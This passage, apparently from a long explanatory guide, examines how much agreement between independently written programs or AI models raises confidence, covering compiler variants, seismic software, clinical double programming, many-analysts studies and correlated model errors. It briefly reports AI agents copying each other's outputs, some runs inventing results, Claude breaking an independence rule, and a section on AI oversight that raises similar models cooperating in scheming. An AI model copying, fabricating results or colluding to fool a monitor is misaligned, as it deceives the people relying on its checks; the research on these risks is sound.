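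The researchers requested 600 variants of 30 functions from widely used software such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL. About 455 passed the projects' tests, but the tool could prove only about 170 equivalent to the originals. Some of the rest were probably correct but used instructions that the proof program could not handle. Others were wrong, including one that passed every test but returned 7,235,012,610 for a pair of inputs on which the original returned 13,398,943,041,538.

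Many of the differences in the source code disappeared during compilation. Of the 73 proven variants in Go, only 36 were still distinct in the compiler's internal representation, and 21 after full optimization. In C, 72 of 97 variants were still distinct at the end of compilation. Two variants that compile to identical instructions give no protection against each other's errors, even if their source code differs.

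The researchers then tried the tool on three known Clang bugs. In each case the compiler mistranslated the original function but none of the variants, so the program stopped instead of returning a wrong result. Three chosen bugs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that rewriting a function can avoid a compiler fault.

Galápagos cannot detect a mistake in the original function, because it keeps only variants that behave exactly as the original does. If the manager's program skips blank discharge dates, so will every proven variant, and all of them will return 3 nights. The tools matter more to her when she compares programs from different authors. Two programs in different languages may call the same library for a difficult calculation, and a fault in that library would affect both.

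## Repeating scientific and statistical computations

Suppose a survey asks 100 people for their yearly income in thousands of dollars. The 95 who answer earn 50 on average, and the survey company enters 999 for the five who don't. A program that averages the whole column returns (95 × 50 + 5 × 999) / 100, or 97.45, almost twice the right figure. Any reimplementation that also averages the whole column returns 97.45, whatever its language or author, so comparing the results doesn't reveal the error.

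The error is in interpreting the numbers, and only the survey's codebook, which explains its codes, can confirm what they mean. Checking the largest incomes would help, because five values of exactly 999 would look suspicious, but a code of 99 would be easier to miss.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents reproduce a published analysis of international survey data. The 1996 household incomes in these data contain the code 999,996 for people who gave no answer, but neither the published article nor its supplement explains how the analysis treated this code. The agents had to guess this and three other undocumented choices. Their guesses differed from run to run, which changed the number of respondents by up to about 1,000 and at least gave a warning that the agents were guessing.

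Many analyses start from a description with gaps like these, so two careful people can get different results without either making a programming mistake.

### Nine packages and one seismic recording

Large scientific programs can disagree even when the description they implement is exact. Oil companies map layers of rock by sending sound into the ground and recording the echoes. The raw recordings usually contain at least as much noise as signal, so software processes them in about 30 mathematical steps before a geologist sees a picture. Competing firms had developed this software separately over about 20 years, often from the same published mathematics.

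Hatton and Roberts (1994), in *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, had nine of the roughly 15 packages process the same data. All nine were written in Fortran and had about 750,000 lines each, of which the test used perhaps 150,000. A 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and every setting. Hatton and Roberts compared the outputs after each of 14 steps that followed published algorithms. Hatton (1997), in *The T-Experiments*, describes how the agreement decayed:

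| Point in the processing | Typical disagreement between packages |
|---|---|
| After reading the data | 0.001% |
| Step 4 | about 8% |
| Steps 6 to 10 | 30% to 100% |
| After a data compression step | about 20% |
| Step 14, the picture the geologist sees | about 100% |

The packages agreed to six significant figures at the start and to only one or two at the end. Geologists relied on two or three figures for some of their conclusions, and Hatton warns that such differences could put a $20 million well in the wrong place.

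Several findings suggest that the programs had faults. Parts of the outputs were shifted by one or two time steps, which typically happens when a program starts a count in the wrong place. Hatton and Roberts corrected for these shifts before calculating the disagreement, so the table does not include them. Hardware differences explain little, because a single package's results had agreed to four significant figures on different computers. Several times, the researchers reported a discrepancy to the developers, who found a fault and eliminated the discrepancy by correcting it.

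Hatton blames faults for the disagreement as a whole, which is plausible, but too few cases were traced to prove it. Vague descriptions made the disagreement worse. The test also included 20 side steps for which companies used their own variants of a method, and the packages disagreed two to seven times as much on those steps.

One package did badly throughout, but among the others, the one furthest from the rest varied. The differences followed the shape of the underlying data, and the results formed clusters, so averaging the nine pictures would not reliably have removed the errors. In a later paper, *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, Hatton adds that each correction brought the packages closer together, but nobody could tell what they were converging on because the rock itself could not be examined directly.

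### The second programmer in clinical trials

Drug companies routinely repeat calculations. Before a company applies for approval of a drug, its programmers turn patient records into datasets and tables, and a second programmer often produces the same outputs separately, which the industry calls *independent double programming*. The second programmer works from the trial's statistical analysis plan, the dataset specifications and the source data, and is not supposed to use the first program. Software then compares the two outputs record by record. If they differ, someone has to find out which program departs from the specification, or whether the specification allows both results.

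In a survey reported in *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming*, 24 of 31 clinical trials units used independent programming, mostly for a trial's primary outcome. Ten had a colleague review the code. Finnemeyer and Phares write in *Next Generation QC Workflow Optimization* that most regulatory guidelines require accurate, traceable and reproducible results but leave the checking method open, though a guide from Britain's medicines regulator suggests double programming as one technique.

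Finnemeyer and Phares, reporting for an industry working group, also describe how the second programmer becomes less independent. The second programmer usually checks their work against the first programmer's results, and occasionally looks at the code. At worst, they work out how the first programmer got a number and reproduce the same error. Even a programmer who works strictly separately can misread the plan or the data in the same way. Finnemeyer and Phares don't report how many errors double programming catches, so its popularity is only weak evidence that it works.

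### A language model as second programmer

By one estimate, this kind of checking takes 30% to 50% of all programming effort in a trial, which makes it an obvious job for a language model. Yan and Zhang (2026), of the drug company Merck, tested Claude in this role in *Eliminating QC Programming Duplication Through Claude AI-Assisted Independent Code Generation*. They used a public package from an Alzheimer's trial with 254 patients, for which validated datasets already existed. Claude received the specifications and the source data, and first had to list how it would derive each variable and where the specifications were unclear. It flagged 11 ambiguities, such as how to treat incomplete dates. The procedure called for a person to review the list before Claude wrote any code.

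Of the 54 variables that Yan and Zhang compared, 43 matched the validated data on every record. The average match for each of the five datasets was between 97.1% and 100%, but some variables were well below their dataset's average. In one dataset of 12,463 records, the visit number matched on only 90.9%, so more than 1,100 records differed. Yan and Zhang attribute the remaining mismatches to gaps in the specification. For example, it was unclear which visit to use as the starting point for body weight, and the resulting differences carried over into the body mass index.

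The work took about 84 minutes, including 46 minutes of human review, compared with an estimated three to five days for a programmer. Claude broke the rule of independence once. The specification didn't define which trial sites were small enough to combine, so one program derived the definition from the validated dataset, which would have made a match on that variable worthless as a check. An automated code review caught this.

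The test measured whether Claude could reproduce datasets that were already correct. A second programmer's job is to expose mistakes in the first program, and testing whether Claude can do that would require planting errors and counting how many the comparison finds. This public package may also have been in Claude's training data. Yan and Zhang keep a human reviewer because two programs written by the same model tend to share misreadings.

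Survey researchers have reported similar accuracy. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) compared data-preparation programs written by five language models with one written by a person. Most models were more than 99% accurate in both Python and R, but one wrote an incorrect file in Python and could not save its output in R.

The model can also have a smaller role. In *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026), a language model matches differently worded labels in the tables of cancer trials, and conventional programs do all the numerical checks.

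### Many analysts, one dataset

Unlike the specification for a clinical dataset, which is meant to settle every choice in advance, a research question usually leaves the choices to the analyst. To find out how much these choices matter, researchers run *many-analysts studies*, in which separate teams analyze the same data to answer the same question.

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same soccer records to find out whether referees showed red cards more often to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant bias and the other nine did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses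 about stock markets. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that the spread between those teams' results was comparable to the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis.

Programming mistakes are unlikely to explain most of this disagreement. Schweinsberg and colleagues (2021), whose work Wilson (2021) reviews in *How Reliable is Scientific Software?*, had analysts examine whether scientists' gender and professional status affect how much they talk in meetings. They excluded analyses with statistical errors or code that others couldn't reproduce, but some of the 29 remaining analyses still found significant effects in opposite directions. Some analysts measured status by job title, and others could use citation counts or the ranking of the scientist's institution. How analysts measured concepts such as status explained part of the spread in results that their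 choice of statistical method did not.

### AI agents as analysts

Many-analysts studies with people are labor-intensive, and the finance study took the equivalent of 27 years of work. Gao and Xiao followed its design with 150 Claude agents for $1,558 in about 25 hours. Each agent tested six hypotheses on ten years of trades in a large American stock fund. Gao and Xiao isolated the agents from each other because, in trial runs without isolation, the agents had found and copied each other's outputs.

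When the agents estimated the yearly growth in trading volume, the middle half of their estimates covered a range of 10.7 percentage points. Nearly all of the spread came from whether they measured volume in dollars or in shares. If the price of a share doubles while the number of shares traded stays the same, volume doubles in dollars but doesn't change in shares. Among agents that used the same measure, the range was 0.25 points or less.

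Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers comment on the reports, which left the spread almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced the spread sharply, but mostly because the agents imitated those reports, and agreement produced by imitation is not evidence that a result is correct.

Do agents vary less than people? Gao and Xiao found that their agents used a narrower range of methods than the human teams, and that each type of Claude model favoured particular measures. Alizadeh and colleagues got a more mixed answer on the immigration question. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each and compared the runs with 20 of the 73 human teams. In the table, "models" means statistical models, of which a team or run could fit as many as it liked:

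| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average models per team or run | 16 | 53 | 18 |
| Models with no significant effect | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Models with a significant negative effect | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Models with a significant positive effect | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |

Codex resembled the human teams. Claude Code tried about three times as many models but rarely found a positive effect, and its estimates clustered more tightly than the human teams' did on three of the seven outcomes. Trying more models in one run doesn't make the next run differ more, so the number of models is a poor guide to how well a second run would check the first. If agents also share a preference for one measure, several of them can agree on a result that would change under another reasonable measure.

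Bertran and colleagues found that results varied widely even when they specified the exact quantity to estimate. They ran four language models nearly 5,000 times on three datasets, including the one about referees. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs, some of which had invented their results. In the remaining runs, estimates for a question about television news and political views still ranged from negative to positive.

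The agents' instructions also affect their conclusions. Across the three datasets, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when Bertran and colleagues told the agents to search for support than when they described the hypothesis as implausible. In the immigration study, a similar instruction raised Claude Code's share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. Anyone comparing two such analyses should therefore compare the estimates, because the written conclusions can differ even when the estimates are nearly the same.

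It is less clear whether an agent's assigned beliefs affect its estimates. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with different assigned beliefs reproduced 72% of the gap between the estimates of human teams with opposing views on immigration. Alizadeh and colleagues found that an assigned anti-immigration view changed agents' methods but not their overall estimates. Reading the reports is not enough to detect such an influence. In the first study, which covered several fields, 78% of the agents' reports passed review by a majority of human experts, though the reports often reached opposite conclusions.

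One can list the reasonable choices in an analysis and run every combination, rather than wait for analysts to disagree. This is called *multiverse analysis*. Gao and Xiao had agents do this for ten published studies. One agent listed the choices, a second discarded the invalid ones before anyone had seen a result, a third ran the rest, and a fourth checked the work. A finding survived if it kept its published direction and remained statistically significant. The main findings survived in 0% to 78% of the valid combinations, and the analysis cost tens of dollars per study. The method covers only the choices that the first agent lists. If that agent doesn't recognize that 999 means "no answer", every combination will include the error.

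### Tracing a difference to its cause

Two analyses can disagree because a program has a fault, because the authors understood an instruction differently, or because they made different choices on a point where experts differ. At first, the analyst sees only two numbers that don't match and can't tell which of these is the cause. A fault needs a correction to the program, an ambiguous instruction needs a clearer description, and for a defensible choice it may be best to report both results.

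The usual way to find the cause is to compare intermediate results. Suppose the hospital manager's two programs report average stays of 5.00 and 5.14 nights. She asks each to print its figures along the way:

| Step | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Records read | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Stays counted | 39,200 | 40,000 |
| Total nights | 196,000 | 205,600 |
| Average nights | 5.00 | 5.14 |

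The programs first differ in the number of stays, so she lists the 800 records that only the second program counted. None has a discharge date. Her description includes unfinished stays, so the error is in the first program, which left them out.

The same table could have appeared if the 800 records had been transfers from another hospital, and it would not have been clear from her description whether to count them. If she knows which she meant, the instruction was unclear and she can add a sentence. But if she has no rule in mind and hospital statisticians count transfers both ways, neither program is wrong.

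A difference at one step carries over into all the later ones, so after finding the first, she should correct it or give both programs the same list of stays, then compare again in case there is another further down. She needs a numerical tolerance at each step so that rounding doesn't count as a difference. Comparing the steps can also expose two errors that cancel out in the final figure. The programs don't have to use the same method throughout, as long as they share some intermediate results. One that counts occupied beds night by night never calculates the length of a stay, but it can still print the number of admissions and the total nights.

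In another study that Wilson reviews, Malik and colleagues (2019) traced differences in this way among programs that map the seafloor by sonar. Maps made from the same data often differed by more than 5 decibels, about a factor of three in echo strength. The researchers asked developers for results from two early stages, the first just after reading the raw data. The results already differed considerably at that first stage, so later processing could not be the only cause.

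In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild the analyses in 48 social-science papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced with the original code. The agents received the data, a description of the methods and empty copies of the tables. They did not receive the original code or results, because in early trials agents had often copied the results. Depending on the system, 75% to 91% of the agents' regression coefficients had the same sign as the originals.

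Another agent then compared the old and new programs behind the tables that matched poorly and looked for the cause of each difference. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, the most common cause was that papers described their methods incompletely or incorrectly, followed by the agents' own mistakes. One paper didn't explain that its data used the code 200 for Democrats, so an agent assumed it was 100.

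The agents were better at finding differences than at explaining them. Human reviewers confirmed that 49 of 53 reported differences were meaningful, but accepted only 33 of 49 explanations and were unsure about ten more. A person should therefore check the explanation, ideally against the description and the data, before changing either program.

*TestSuiteBench* (2026) describes a way to use such explanations to improve a specification. Coding agents write a program and a set of tests from a draft. The procedure attributes each failure either to an agent's bad work or to a flaw in the draft, and an agent then repairs the flaws. The cycle repeats until the draft accounts for fewer than 5% of the generated tests' failures. This method requires an existing trusted program and trusted tests. The manager has neither, so she would have to decide for herself what her description should have been.

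### Large programs rebuilt by coding agents

Tracing takes more of the work when agents rebuild a whole application. *Jas* describes a drawing program with 27 tools and a specification of about 23,000 lines. One developer used Claude to produce five versions in 120 to 160 hours over seven weeks of evenings. Four were full applications in Rust, Swift, OCaml and Python, and the fifth was a simpler browser version. Manual testing across the versions was the slowest part.

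The versions differed in details that the specification had left open. A colour with zero saturation is grey whatever its hue. When a user dragged the saturation down to zero, two versions also reset the hue to zero, so a user who started with green and raised the saturation again got red. The other two kept the hue, so the colour returned to green. The developer noticed the difference within an hour of testing and added a rule to keep the hue.

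In the developer's experience, a second version exposes most gaps of this kind and a third finds some subtler ones. Further versions mainly confirm that earlier corrections have reached every version. This is one person's impression, not based on a count of the gaps. Not all the examples are clearly gaps. In one, a colour code reverted to its old value when the user pressed OK, but only in the Python version, which looks more like an ordinary fault.

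The five versions were also far from independent. Each used an interpreter, a program that reads the specification and builds the application from it. The interpreter was first written in Python, and the developer reused or translated it for the other versions, so a mistake in it could have reached all five. Corrections passed from one version to the next in a fixed order. The project is therefore better evidence about finding gaps in a specification than about catching shared programming mistakes. Jones concluded that the question of correctness had moved from the code to the specification.

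Some large programs already have an outside check. In *js262-faceoff*, Seconds_0 (2026) gave several language models eight hours, plus an hour to finish up, to write a program in C that runs JavaScript, and scored each program by how many of 91,280 official JavaScript test cases it passed. These tests come with expected results, so they can expose a mistake that every version shares, if one of the tests covers it. A researcher with a new dataset has no such tests, and would have to find the five incomes of 999 by looking at the data or reading the codebook.

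## How much an agreement should raise confidence

If the manager's two programs both print 5.2 nights, how sure can she be that 5.2 is right? The answer depends on three probabilities:

- a, the probability that the first result is right, before she sees the second
- s, the probability that the second result matches the first if the first is right
- c, the probability that the second result matches the first if the first is wrong

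The results match and are right with probability a × s, and they match and are wrong with probability (1 − a) × c. Once she has seen them match, the probability that the first is right is therefore

P(right | match) = as / (as + (1 − a)c)

Take a thousand such requests, with a = 0.8 and s = 0.9. The first result is right in 800 of them, and the second matches it in 720. The first result is wrong in the other 200, and c determines how many of those also get a match:

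| c | Wrong results with a match | Probability of being right after a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 720/722 = 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 720/820 = 87.8% |
| 0.9 | 180 | 720/900 = 80% |

In the last row the manager gains nothing, because right and wrong results get a match equally often. If c is larger than s, a match should lower her confidence. In the earlier example with three possible averages, two programs match on the right average with probability 0.1225 and on a wrong one with probability 0.2425. A matching pair is therefore right 33.6% of the time, slightly less than the 35% for a single program.

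Of the three numbers, c matters most. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.5 raises the chance that a matched result is wrong from 0.3% to 12.2%. With c at 0.01, the manager can still be 99.5% sure after a match even if a much worse second program lowers s from 0.9 to 0.5. A poor guess at a also does little harm, since she would still be 98.9% sure if she started from a = 0.5. But she can't determine c from the match itself. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) makes the same point about panels of models, where the verdicts alone can't distinguish a unanimously wrong panel from a unanimously right one.

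### Matching errors and coincident failures

Most of the experiments on N-version programming counted coincident failures, which are only part of c. For a second program to match a wrong result, it has to fail on the same input and also give the same wrong output:

c = P(second fails | first fails) × P(outputs match | both fail)

For human programs on the 3n+1 contest problem, the two factors were about 0.43 and 0.69 when the larger number came first. If both figures held for the same group of programs, c would be about 0.30.

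The second factor depends on how many outputs are possible. On a question with one right and three wrong options, two wrong models with unrelated errors will match a third of the time. An average stay between 0.00 and 19.99 nights can take 2,000 values, so unrelated errors will hardly ever match, except on natural defaults such as 0. If two programs print the same wrong average, such as 4.83, they almost certainly share a fault.

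The experiment by Ron and colleagues allows a rough estimate for whole programs. Here, a version counts as right if it never failed on the million inputs, and 27 of the 48 versions (56%) met that standard. Two versions match if their outputs agreed on all million inputs. Assuming that versions with identical failures also gave identical wrong outputs, 472 pairs match, of which 351 are pairs of right programs and 121 are pairs of faulty ones. A match therefore raises the probability that a program is right from 56% to only 74%. The corresponding c is about 0.25, and nearly all of it comes from the mistake about circles.

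### How often models give the same wrong answer

Direct measurements of matching errors come mostly from multiple-choice tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models made the same mistakes, using published answers from two leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

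More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often. According to the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies do so 60% of the time, rising to 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face data, the same increase in accuracy raises the rate only from 40% to 45%. Having the same developer added about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face.

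*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found a similar pattern in a small comparison of newer models. GPT-4.1 and each of three Claude models chose the same wrong option on 50% to 71% of the graduate-level science questions that both missed. If their choices had been unrelated, the figure would have been 27% to 38%. Each comparison used only 12 to 15 questions, and for the largest Claude model the difference could be chance.

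The questions may cause some of these matches. One wrong option may be much more tempting than the others, or the answer key may be wrong. If the key is wrong, two good models that both choose the right option count as sharing an error, which could partly explain why these matches become more common as accuracy rises.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. They had 38 models answer the questions in ten test collections five times each. For every pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general, and from this calculated how often the pair should match. The pairs matched more often than expected, by about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is the expected rate and 1 is complete agreement.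 But the correction doesn't account for differences in question difficulty, so part of the excess may come from models failing on the same questions rather than from choosing the same wrong answer when they fail.

Tieman and Markou also found a possible way to choose a second model without an oracle. They compressed samples of the models' ordinary writing together, since texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than separately. After they removed the effect of how often each character occurs, the excess similarity was 0.167 among the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 among the least similar. They have not tested whether choosing dissimilar models improves a vote.

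Models in a large panel can agree on a wrong answer because they share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5% alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some mistakes followed a pattern, such as avoiding answers like "none of the above".

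Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting doesn't help because the models fail together. The vote scored higher than 11 of the 15 models and almost ten points above the average score of 74.6%. It scored lower than the best model partly because weak models had as many votes as strong ones. Someone who doesn't know which model is best at Colombian law would still do better with the vote than with a model picked at random.

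### More than two in agreement

A third or fourth matching result adds less than one might expect. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives a formula for the probability that M models all give the same wrong answer. In the notation of the difficulty function, it is

P(all wrong and matching) = q^M × E[θ^M]

where θ is the probability that a model fails on a given problem, and q is the probability that a model that fails gives the most popular wrong answer. Suppose each model is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, so that q is 1. The next table compares independent errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.5, using the distribution of difficulty that Liu assumes:

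| Models that all agree | Probability of being right, independent errors | Probability of being right, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.1% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 88.4% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 90.1% |

When their errors are correlated, four models that agree are less convincing than two independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar effect for ten models that judged which of two answers was better. Their shared errors made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Using other model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors.

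Liu also counted how often four models from different companies all gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on 60 math competition problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. It happened on 3.0% of graduate science questions and on 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with up to ten options per question. Liu attributes the last figure to the multiple-choice format, but four models choosing at random among nine wrong options would all match only once in 729 cases. Shared misconceptions or wrong answer keys are more likely causes.

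### From questions to programs

Some methods for selecting programs assume that these results don't apply to programs. *UCoder* (2025), which trains a model on its own most consistent programs, assumes that correct programs all give the same outputs while incorrect ones fail in different ways. Results on open-ended answers partly support this. Ding found that a model's wrong answers to competition mathematics problems were often scattered over many numbers, whereas on four-option questions the model repeatedly chose the same wrong letter.

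A large range of possible outputs prevents accidental matches, but not matches caused by a shared error. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) describes a contest problem on which a model's program and a separately generated rule for checking its output contained the same error, so the wrong program passed. A loose tolerance can also produce matches. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that different models' numerical estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction, and this barely changed when they removed the 5.5% of questions with suspect answer keys. Two such estimates will seldom be exactly equal, but a tester who accepts anything within 20% may count them as agreeing.

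In a small study of programs, Liu ran a panel of models on the 164 HumanEval tasks. The panel was unanimous on 147 of them, and 95.2% of the programs selected for those tasks were correct, compared with 52.9% for the other 17. Of the 15 wrong programs, 7 had unanimous agreement and 8 did not. Unanimity raised the chance of a correct program from 91% overall to 95%, a modest gain for the work of several models. The tasks are short and have been public for years, so the proportions may be different for programs that analyze a hospital's admissions file.

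Two findings about stronger models also seem to conflict, but they concern different factors of c. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors. They looked only at questions that both models got wrong and checked whether the wrong answers matched. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* reports that the failures of stronger models' programs were less similar to those of other models' programs. That study compared which tests the programs failed, whatever they printed. Both findings can be true if strong models seldom fail together but tend to give the same wrong output when they do.

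The tasks may also explain the difference. In the programming study, reference programs supplied the expected outputs, so the answer key probably contained fewer wrong answers. Multiplying the two factors would settle whether c rises or falls as models improve, but nobody has published both for the same set of programs. For now, it would be unwise to assume that two strong models check each other either better or worse than two weak ones.

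### What the check costs

At the 54 cents per attempt reported in *When Talk Isn't Code*, a second program for each of the thousand requests would cost $540. Almeida and colleagues point out that extra versions also need validation, maintenance and deployment, but those costs matter mainly for programs that stay in use. For a single check, the main expense is the time people spend finding out why two results differ. Suppose each disagreement takes half an hour to settle. With a = 0.8 and s = 0.9 as before, the work comes to:

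| c | Disagreements | Errors found, out of 200 | Hours of work | Time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 278 | 198 | 139 | 42 minutes |
| 0.5 | 180 | 100 | 90 | 54 minutes |
| 0.9 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 2.5 hours |

In each row, 80 of the disagreements are false alarms, in which the first result was right. A second program that shares most of the first one's faults produces the fewest disagreements to investigate, so a check that seldom finds any may look efficient when it is nearly useless. False alarms also make up a larger share of disagreements as programs improve. If a and s are both 0.99 and c is 0.1, a thousand requests produce about 19 disagreements, of which 10 are false alarms.

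In 1997, Hatton asked whether the money for writing several versions of a program would be better spent on one good one. According to Ron and colleagues, he answered that several versions can be worth having in practice even when their failures are not independent. The 1986 data support him. A vote of three versions failed about one nineteenth as often as a single version, and it would have been hard to make one program nineteen times as reliable for three times the money.

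With language models, the better program may cost very little extra, because the buyer only has to choose a stronger model. The best single model beat the votes both in the July study of twelve models and on Colombian law, so the manager should send her first request to the best model she has and buy a second version only to check the first.

More testing is the other alternative. Shimeall and Leveson compared voting with testing, code reading and other methods on the same eight programs, and found that no method made the others redundant.

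The quickest tests should come first. The manager can work out the average for her three patients by hand in a few minutes. A program that prints 3 instead of 12 fails that test no matter how many other programs agree with it, because she didn't get the expected output from a program. She can't write a test for a case she hasn't thought of, but a second version may help there. She can also avoid unnecessary versions by starting with two and ordering a third only when they differ. Ding found that stopping once a model's answers agreed reduced the number of samples by 60% without increasing the error rate.

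### Supervising work that people cannot check

The same calculation applies when people supervise models whose work is too long or too difficult for them to check, since they often ask another model to check it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Even after allowing for accuracy, the judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, which was more accurate.

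Shared errors can inflate a model's score without any favouritism, since a judge that would make the same mistake will accept it as correct. Kim and colleagues found the same effect when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. Models weaker than the judge scored too high, especially if they came from the same company, while stronger models scored too low because the judge gave no credit for right answers to questions it had got wrong.

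Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even across developers. They warn that people may come to rely on models for oversight just as the models' blind spots are becoming more alike. The evidence covers only multiple-choice questions and models from early 2025 or before, and the cause of the correlation is unknown. In a separate experiment, a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers improved more when the two made different mistakes, so variety among models seems useful for training as well as for checking.

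A supervisor can ask the second model to do the task itself, without seeing the first model's work. Liu tested this on 30 competition problems, using 12 candidate answers to each from a single model. When the model scored its own candidates, it picked a right answer to 30% of the problems. Its most common answer was right on 36.7%, and the answer favoured by a panel of models that had solved the problems separately was right on 56.7%, the highest score possible with those candidates. Some of the panel's members may simply have been better at mathematics, though Liu reports that the advantage remained when the models were equally accurate.

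The supervisor has to estimate c to know how much an agreement should raise her confidence. She can give both models tasks with known answers and count how often, when the first model is wrong, the second gives the same wrong answer. If she finds no match among 20 wrong results, c could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. To show at the same level that c is below 1%, she needs 299 wrong results without a match, which means about 1,500 tasks if the first model is right 80% of the time. The tasks with known answers may also be easier than the ones she wants to check.

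Comparing more models with each other won't replace those known answers. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) shows, for models that give numerical scores, that comparisons reveal how the models' biases differ but not a bias they all share, just as comparing two bathroom scales won't reveal that both read a kilogram too high. Goel and colleagues add that similar models might find it easier to cooperate, including in scheming. If models deliberately matched their answers only when the stakes were high, a value of c measured on ordinary tasks would be far too low.

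A person may be a better second source than another AI model, although the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, whereas earlier research on human forecasters had found 0.1 to 0.3. But Spiro calculates an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so forecasters make similar errors whenever an event is one that nobody could foresee. If two forecasters answered 50% to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1. The human figures also come from different questions.

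A supervisor doesn't have time to repeat every computation, but if she checks only disagreements, she will miss every shared error. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared models' answers to the same questions in English and in another language. The two answers agreed in 11,401 cases, and both were wrong in 225 of these, or about 2%. At that rate, a reviewer who picks agreements at random has to check about fifty to find one error. The paper proposes starting with the agreements whose written reasoning differs most between the two languages, because those questions tend to be harder and shared errors are more common among them.
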